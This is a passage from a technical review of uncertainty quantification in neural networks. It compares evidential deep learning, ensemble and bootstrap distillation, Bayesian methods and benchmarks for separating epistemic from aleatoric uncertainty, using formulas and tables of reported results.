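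Fathullah and Gales had obtained much better results on CIFAR-100 with their own version of S2D and a different architecture. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, S2D's total uncertainty had an AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary network's total uncertainty. S2D's aleatoric score reached 87.7%, but its epistemic score, which was supposed to represent missing knowledge, reached only 81.2%.

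### The number of models and the cost

Shen and colleagues varied the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100. Detection improved with more networks, more so on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This is plausible because five predictions give only a rough estimate of their spread, particularly with 100 classes.

If every network makes the same number of passes over its 80% subset, training 100 of them takes about 80 times as much computation as training one on all the data, and the student adds a further training run. Once trained, the student needs only one forward pass per prediction. Yoon and Kim write that distillation methods typically need several forward passes, but this applies to collecting the predictions used to train the student.

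The developer also doesn't have to store all the models. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) samples around 100,000 sets of weights from an approximate posterior and updates the student as it goes. This saves memory but not the computation needed to produce the samples.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

Shen and colleagues say that the distilled students also have a "clear advantage" in selective classification, but the Fisher-weighted method of Deng and colleagues has the highest AUROC on both data sets. It does, however, make more classification errors than the students do.

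AUROC does not depend on how many predictions are wrong, but a user also cares how many errors get through. If a is the accuracy and A the AUROC, then the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rate of withholding from none to all, is

a(1 − a)(1 − A) + (1 − a)²/2.

To see why, we can pick one image at random and withhold every image more uncertain than it. The first term is the chance that this image is classified correctly and a second random image is misclassified and less uncertain. The second term is the chance that both images are misclassified and the second image is less uncertain. The last column for each data set applies this formula to the accuracies and AUROCs that Shen and colleagues report, with entropy as the score. All values are percentages.

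| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | Errors accepted | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 88.7 | 90.1 | 1.6 | 54.3 | 81.8 | 15.0 |
| Squared error (Sensoy et al.) | 89.9 | 89.7 | 1.4 | 62.9 | 84.5 | 10.5 |
| Fisher-weighted squared error (Deng et al.) | 88.2 | 90.4 | 1.7 | 55.9 | 85.8 | 13.2 |
| EnD² | 89.4 | 89.8 | 1.5 | 65.0 | 83.0 | 10.0 |
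| S2D | 89.1 | 89.4 | 1.6 | 61.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 89.4 | 90.3 | 1.5 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 9.8 |

By this measure, Bootstrap Distillation is best on CIFAR-100, although the original 2018 method comes close with one network instead of 101. On CIFAR-10 the two perform almost equally well. EnD² and Bootstrap Distillation have lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than either squared-error method, so their lead there comes from higher accuracy. Averaging many networks is a well-known way to improve accuracy, so these results provide little evidence about whether the width of the student's distribution is right.

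### Does the student disagree where the models do?

Like the older losses, the distillation loss doesn't constrain the evidence for unfamiliar inputs if the developer records predictions only for training images. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* shows this with points from three spiral arms. An ensemble of 100 networks disagreed far from the spirals, but the student had patches of low epistemic uncertainty there. Adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions for them, largely removed the patches. Similarly, adding CIFAR-10 images to the distillation of a CIFAR-100 student raised its AUROC from 83.8% to 86.5% when tested on photographs of scenes. Unlike Prior Network training, distillation doesn't require labels showing which of the added inputs are foreign, because the ensemble's disagreement supplies the target.

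Even with suitable inputs, a Dirichlet distribution may be the wrong shape. Suppose half the networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). Their mutual information is 0.368. The forward-KL fit is approximately Beta(0.65, 0.65), which has a mutual information of 0.26 and puts much of its mass in the middle, where no network's prediction lies. A fitted Dirichlet can also overstate uncertainty. On foreign images, the CIFAR-10 student in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* was consistently more uncertain than its ensemble. This did not harm detection and may have helped it, because it moved familiar and foreign images further apart.

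For the same reason, a high AUROC cannot show that a student has copied its ensemble. Fathullah and Gales distilled five S2D networks into one Dirichlet student and used its epistemic score to detect house numbers. The student's AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 85.1% for the five networks. A second student, designed to keep more of their diversity by predicting a distribution over Dirichlet distributions, reached only 74.5%. These are single runs, but if detection depended on how well a student reproduced the ensemble, the first student should not have beaten the ensemble.

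Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, avoid the Dirichlet distribution by giving one network a separate output branch for each ensemble member. The branches share most of their computation and can represent several clusters of predictions. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, object that the branches must split early to perform well, which takes more computation and memory, and that the method models the ensemble in more detail than necessary.

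### A separate λ for every input

Ryabinin and colleagues also found that the original loss fails when there are many classes. They could not get training to start converging on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or on English–German translation, which has about 40,000.

The gradient explains why. For class k, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is

α_k · [dg(α_k) − dg(S) − average of log π_k^(m)].

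Suppose a student starts from a flat distribution over 1,000 classes, and the ensemble gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest equally. The derivative is about −7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the other 999, so training mostly matches tiny differences between improbable classes. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivatives are about −1 and 0.001.

Their solution is to summarise the ensemble as a Dirichlet distribution first and to minimise the reverse KL divergence to that. If m(x) is the ensemble's average prediction, the target is Dir(**1** + β(x)·m(x)), where

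β(x) = (C − 1) / {2 Σ m_c(x) [log m_c(x) − average of log π_c^(m)(x)]}.

The sum in the denominator is zero when all the networks agree and grows as they disagree more, so β(x) is large where they agree. Students trained this way outperformed networks trained from scratch on both tasks and gave uncertainty estimates competitive with the ensemble's.

This target has the same form as the one in Theorem 5.1, Dir(**1** + η(x)/λ), with the ensemble's average prediction in place of the true class probabilities and β(x) in place of 1/λ. The two-coin example showed that the standard loss would need a separate λ(x) for each input. Distillation provides one by measuring disagreement between the models, without counting similar images. In principle, common and rare groups can then receive different amounts of evidence, if the models disagree more about the rare group.

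### Bayesian hybrids

Another option is to keep several evidential networks, or a distribution over their weights, when making predictions. The variance of the class probabilities then has two parts:

Var(π) = E[Var(π|ψ)] + Var(E[π|ψ]).

The first is the average width of the individual networks' distributions, and the second is the disagreement between their mean predictions. If each network learned from labels with a standard evidential loss, only the second part can shrink as data accumulate. For the coin with λ = 0.1, the first part remains at 0.017 however many flips there are. The sum of the two therefore has the original fault of not vanishing with more data. To avoid this, a hybrid must either report the disagreement alone or change how the individual networks learn their widths.

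*Beyond Dirichlet-based Models* (Wang and Ji, 2024) combines Bayesian neural networks with evidential learning in response to the debate over whether a single network can estimate epistemic uncertainty. To reduce computation, the method uses a Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around one trained set of weights, and the network learns from the resulting variation in its own predictions. The method then refines the output with a normalizing flow, a flexible transformation that lets the second-order distribution take shapes a Dirichlet cannot. Wang and Ji report more accurate and robust uncertainty estimates. A Laplace approximation normally narrows as data accumulate, so its width depends on sample size, unlike that of fixed noise. But it describes only networks close to the trained one and leaves out different solutions that fit the data equally well.

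### Cheaper substitutes

The computation required is a greater obstacle for language models, where training 100 copies is rarely practical. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distils Bayesian or ensemble versions of a language model into a student that needs one pass, and compares Dirichlet students with ordinary softmax students on text classification. The Dirichlet student was better calibrated and more stable when the teacher was BayesPE, which combines a model's answers to several differently worded prompts. With a teacher based on a Laplace approximation, the softmax student remained competitive. The teacher also determines what the spread means. Variation between prompts shows how sensitive an answer is to wording, not how much it would change with other training data.

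Yoon and Kim's flexible evidential network needs no sampled models and runs only 1.3% slower than a standard evidential network. Its epistemic score also fell in the test with growing training sets. Their comparison included two other single-network methods but not Bootstrap Distillation, so it does not show whether the 100 extra networks make the width more accurate. The methods still differ in theory, because the flexible network's loss does not explain why its score fell, whereas the spread between estimates from different subsets of the data must shrink if the estimate converges as the sample grows.

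*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Farahi, 2026) again makes evidence depend on how densely the training data cover an input. The paper derives standard evidential training as approximate inference in a Bayesian model that raises the likelihood to a power, and concludes that the standard method mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty and is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Estimating density takes much less computation than measuring the disagreement of 100 networks. But Posterior Networks also used density, and their training loss could adjust it until the total evidence reached the usual fixed target. A density-based count can avoid this only if the classification loss cannot adjust the density in the same way. Even then, it would count nearby examples without showing how much they constrain the prediction. For example, a thousand similar scans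 may be enough to settle an easy diagnosis but not a hard one.

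## Do Bayesian networks and ensembles pass the same tests?

Shen and colleagues criticize evidential networks because their epistemic scores do not fall as data accumulate and their aleatoric scores depend on λ. Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks fail similar tests, though mostly for different reasons. In one experiment, they fail more often than evidential networks do.

### Two requirements for an epistemic score

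*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) sets two formal requirements for an epistemic uncertainty score. The score must never rise when the training set grows, much as Bengs and colleagues required. It must also never fall when the model gains parameters, because a more flexible model allows more explanations of the same data.

Bayesian linear regression meets both. With P uncorrelated input features, N observations, noise variance σ² and prior variance σ₀² for each weight, the average variance due to uncertainty about the weights is

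P / (1/σ₀² + N/σ²),

which grows with P and falls with N.

Mutual information computed from an exact posterior meets the first requirement on average. If Y is the label at a test input and Y′ is a new training label, observing Y′ lowers the score on average by I(Y; Y′), the mutual information between the two labels, which cannot be negative. A single surprising label can still raise the score.

The second requirement has weaker support. Under exact inference, a large model is only guaranteed to score at least as high as the average of the smaller models it contains, weighted by their posterior probability, so a particular smaller model can still score higher. Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge that the average is of little use for comparing two given models.

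They tested small networks of five sizes, with between 128 and 2,048 units in the first hidden layer, on nested training sets ranging from 0.5% of the available images to all of them. The table shows the percentage of times the average mutual information fell when the training set grew to the next size, and the percentage of times it rose when the network grew to the next size. A perfect method would score 100% throughout.

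| Method | More data: digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Larger network: digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100 | 92 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78 | 55 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 | 88 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| Evidential network | 92 | 88 | 92 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 100 |

The ordinary ensemble's score should fall each time the training set grows, but on CIFAR-10 it failed to do so more than half the time. When trained on few images, the networks made similar predictions, so their disagreement started too low. Label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each training label, made this worse by pulling all the networks towards the same prediction.

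The evidential network's 92% on CIFAR-10 may be compatible with the flat curves that Shen and colleagues found. The percentages record only the direction of each change, so even a tiny fall counts as a success. This network also follows Sensoy and colleagues' method, whose original loss sets no finite target for clearly labelled images, whereas the flat curves came from four reverse-KL methods with a fixed target.

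Larger networks had lower scores in nearly every comparison for all four existing methods, and Fellaji and colleagues do not know why. They attribute the failures in the tests with growing data to poor approximation of the posterior, since an exact posterior would pass those tests on average.

### The conflictual loss

Their remedy is an ensemble in which each network slightly favours a different class. The network assigned to class c minimises

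−Σ [log p(y|x) + 0.05·log p(c|x)],

where the sum runs over the training examples. In effect, every twenty real examples come with one invented example of class c. Where data are scarce, these preferences make the networks disagree.

Fellaji and colleagues report that the method does not reduce accuracy. It raised the average AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images from 69.1% to 74.2% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 88.3% to 86.2% on digits.

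The loss has a flaw that the paper does not discuss. The invented examples grow in number with the real ones, so their influence never fades. At an input with class probabilities η, the ideal prediction of the network assigned to class c is

(η + 0.05·e_c) / 1.05.

For a coin that lands heads on 70% of its flips, one network predicts 0.714 and the other 0.667, whether the data contain ten flips or ten million. For a clearly labelled image with ten classes, the ideal predictions have a mutual information of 0.099, close to the ordinary ensemble's average of 0.102 on CIFAR-10. The constant 0.05 sets a floor under the epistemic score, much as λ does in evidential training. Adding a fixed number of invented examples to the whole training set would remove this floor. As published, the method passes the directional tests even though its ideal score would not fall to zero with unlimited data.

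### Can the two scores be told apart?

Separate epistemic and aleatoric scores are useful only if each contains information that the other lacks. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce second-order distributions, among them dropout, ensembles, a Laplace approximation, Sensoy and colleagues' method and Posterior Networks. For each of these twelve, Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether expected entropy and mutual information rank the test images in the same order.

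The two scores gave almost the same ranking. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part by comparing epistemic scores with how much human annotators disagreed, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

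The formula for mutual information probably accounts for some of the rest. If two networks predict 0.6 and 0.4 for an ambiguous image, the mutual information is 0.020. For a clear image, the same difference in their logits might produce predictions of 0.993 and 0.985, with a mutual information of 0.0008, which is 25 times lower.

The evidential methods also showed the correlation, but they were the best at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones on ImageNet. Their classification accuracy was lower, and the advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy. Their lower accuracy also put them at a disadvantage when the system withheld its most uncertain predictions.

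Two separate methods gave a better pair of scores. The Mahalanobis distance of an image's features from the training data and the entropy of an ordinary classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with each other. The distance score was also the best at detecting slightly corrupted images, but its developers' procedure tunes it on examples of the corruption, and it was no longer the best when the corruption was one level stronger.

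The benchmark is also a reason to be cautious about CIFAR-10 results, which much of the debate over evidential deep learning relies on. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression tasks in which they could calculate the correct epistemic uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated the outcomes from functions drawn from a known prior, so they knew the posterior over functions. They made 312 tasks by varying the prior, the noise and the coverage of the training data, and ran 17 methods on them ten times each.

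The methods' epistemic scores had average rank correlations of between 0.16 and 0.69 with the correct values. Deep evidential regression was one of the two worst methods, and the two best used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The ranking was fairly stable across priors, noise types and data sets.

The ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric scores were less entangled than the 2024 results suggest. In these tasks, the true posterior variance and the true noise themselves had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.36 between the ensemble's two scores and 0.57 between those of deep evidential regression. The latter is probably higher because the method's epistemic score is its aleatoric score divided by v, so the two rank inputs alike unless v varies enough.

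The results may differ from the 2024 benchmark partly because the task changed. In regression, the scores are variances, and the spread of the predicted means does not depend on where those means lie. Class probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so their spread is linked to where they lie.

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting foreign inputs is a good substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty directly. They trained the methods on white wines and tested how well they picked out red ones. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 97%, while deep evidential regression came last with 48%. When they chose red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble led with 67% and deep evidential regression rose to fourth place with 57%. The two best methods in the main benchmark fell to about 54%. The ranking of methods at detection therefore depends on how the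 foreign inputs differ from the training data.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Ensembles, the bootstrap and Bayesian posteriors all measure disagreement among models, so they miss any error that all the models share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes current epistemic scores fundamentally incomplete.

The earlier case of straight lines fitted to a curve shows how large the error can be. Suppose y is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. We draw many training sets and fit a line with constant noise to each. The best line is flat at a height of 1/3, so it is wrong by 0.33 at x = 0, where the curve is zero.

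| Training examples | Standard deviation of the lines at x = 0 | Error of the average line at x = 0 | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

With more data, the lines converge on the same wrong answer. The estimated noise is three times its true value because the fitting procedure counts the gap between the lines and the curve as noise. This shared bias makes the epistemic score too low and the aleatoric score too high.

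Flexible neural networks can represent the curve, but limited data and regularisation can bias them in a similar way. Jiménez and colleagues used a sine curve that oscillates rapidly where the noise is small and slowly where the noise is large. Their reference was the spread of 200 networks, trained from ten random starts on each of 20 fresh data sets. The next table gives some of their results, averaged over the test inputs.

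| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | 500 examples | Error in aleatoric score, 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrap | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
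| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 7.87 | 1.94 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The ensemble underestimated even the variance, partly because its members all trained on the same data. The bootstrap did no better, although its networks trained on different samples. Bootstrap Distillation may therefore underestimate the variance too, since a student can at best reproduce the spread of its teachers.

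Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior over weights, gave a variance about 50 times the reference with 100 examples. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function. They also advise users to treat epistemic scores as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This advice fits the ensemble and the bootstrap, but their results make it risky for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

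Deep evidential regression behaved differently from all the other methods. Its epistemic variance quadrupled as the training set grew, and its aleatoric score became less accurate. Its match with the reference at 500 examples is probably a coincidence.

Wizgall and colleagues include the shared error in their definition of epistemic uncertainty. For squared error, it equals

posterior variance + (model's prediction − posterior mean)².

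Every method they tested tracked the posterior variance better than this sum. Users need to know about a model's bias, even if it is unfair to expect the model to estimate it (a model that could calculate its bias could also correct it). Data held back from training can reveal this error. In the example with the lines, held-back outcomes would mostly fall below the line near x = 0 and above it near the ends. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately in this way.

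### Is the entropy formula itself at fault?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question the scores even when the second-order distribution is correct. They accept that total entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information, but doubt that these two parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

They argue that an epistemic score should be largest for a flat distribution, which usually represents complete ignorance. For a coin, the flat distribution has a mutual information of 0.19. A belief that the coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails has a mutual information of 0.69, the highest possible value, even though it rules out every coin that can land both ways.

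Mutual information is defensible as a narrower measure, of how much of the uncertainty about the next flip would disappear if we learned the coin's probability of heads. Learning it would remove only 28% of the uncertainty in the first case, but all of it in the second. Differential entropy instead measures how widely the belief is spread over possible coins, and it is largest for the flat distribution.

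Wimmer and colleagues also require an epistemic score to stay the same when a distribution moves without changing its width. Mutual information fails this test too. It is 0.020 for two networks that predict 0.6 and 0.4, but 0.042 for two that predict 0.95 and 0.75. This behaviour is also defensible, because a label distinguishes the second pair of networks better than the first.

Their objection to the aleatoric score is harder to answer. Under a flat belief about a coin, the expected entropy is 0.5, but the coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.69. The score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and it depends on what the learner knows. With a good posterior, this problem shrinks as data accumulate.

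Jiménez and colleagues cite this paper and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Smith and colleagues (2024), as evidence that such decompositions are theoretically dubious. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds with separate measures for each class. But switching to the variance of a class probability would not satisfy the first requirement, because the variance is 0.083 for the flat belief about the coin and 0.25 for the belief in a coin that always lands the same way. The entropy formulas are still used, for example in the 2026 benchmark for *probly*, which applies them to an ensemble of ten networks.

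This dispute has little effect on the case against evidential training, because the whole Dirichlet distribution at the evidential optimum does not depend on the amount of data, and so neither does any score computed from it.

### Testing epistemic calibration

In June 2026, Hoarau proposed an error measure for epistemic calibration, the requirement that events occur as often as the mean prediction implies among inputs with the same second-order distribution. The measure applies to two-class problems and works as follows:

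1. Sort the test inputs into groups that receive similar predictions from every network in the collection.
2. In each group, find the frequency f of the event and each network's average prediction.
3. Average the squared distances between f and these predictions, then subtract the average variance of the networks' predictions.
4. Average the absolute values of the results, weighted by group size.

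If all inputs in a group receive identical predictions, step 3 gives (f − m)², where m is the mean prediction.

Hoarau tested nine methods on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with ten tasks per image dataset, each to distinguish one class from the rest. On CIFAR-10, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units, had the lowest errors, at about 0.01 or less. Ensembles and a Laplace approximation also had errors of around 0.01, and random forests about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had a poor average only because its error was 0.24 on one task, recognising trucks; it rounded to zero on the other nine. Three methods using distances or densities did worse, but they produce no second-order distribution, so Hoarau constructed one for them and included them only as illustrations.

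The measure squares prediction errors, so a small value can correspond to noticeable mistakes. If the mean prediction is off by seven percentage points in every group, the value is only 0.005.

Hoarau did not test an evidential network, but one could do well because the criterion does not measure the width. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the evidential optimum at λ = 0.1 has an error of only about 0.001.

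The test can also miss a shared bias. Suppose every network predicts 0.5 for a group of patients, but half of them have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half have a true risk of 0.9. The event happens to half the group, so the networks pass with an error of zero. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the variance of the predictions contains no information about the outcome beyond the mean, and presents this as compatible with Jiménez and colleagues' argument. Calibration can support trust in a model's average over a group of inputs without guaranteeing that its prediction for any one of them is accurate.

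### Which faults come from evidential training?

For an ensemble or a Bayesian network, a better approximation to the posterior should help the epistemic score respond to the amount of data, because the score from an exact posterior does so on average. With a standard evidential loss, better optimisation brings the network closer to a target that does not depend on the amount of data. This target is also why the aleatoric score depends on λ and why common and rare groups are treated equally at the optimum. The corresponding fault in deep evidential regression is that the outcomes do not determine how the uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

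Methods that use several networks can also have such faults. In the conflictual ensemble, a constant in the loss for each example can fix how much the members disagree.

Every method that estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of its predictions is unable to detect a bias that those predictions share. These methods also depend on choices that the data do not determine, such as the prior, the architecture and the amount of regularisation. In classification, a method's epistemic and aleatoric scores rank images in much the same order, both for evidential networks and for competing methods.

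If the hospital with only 50 scans of children replaced its evidential network with an ensemble, the score could reflect how little the networks had learned about children. But it would give no warning if all the networks misread those scans in the same way.
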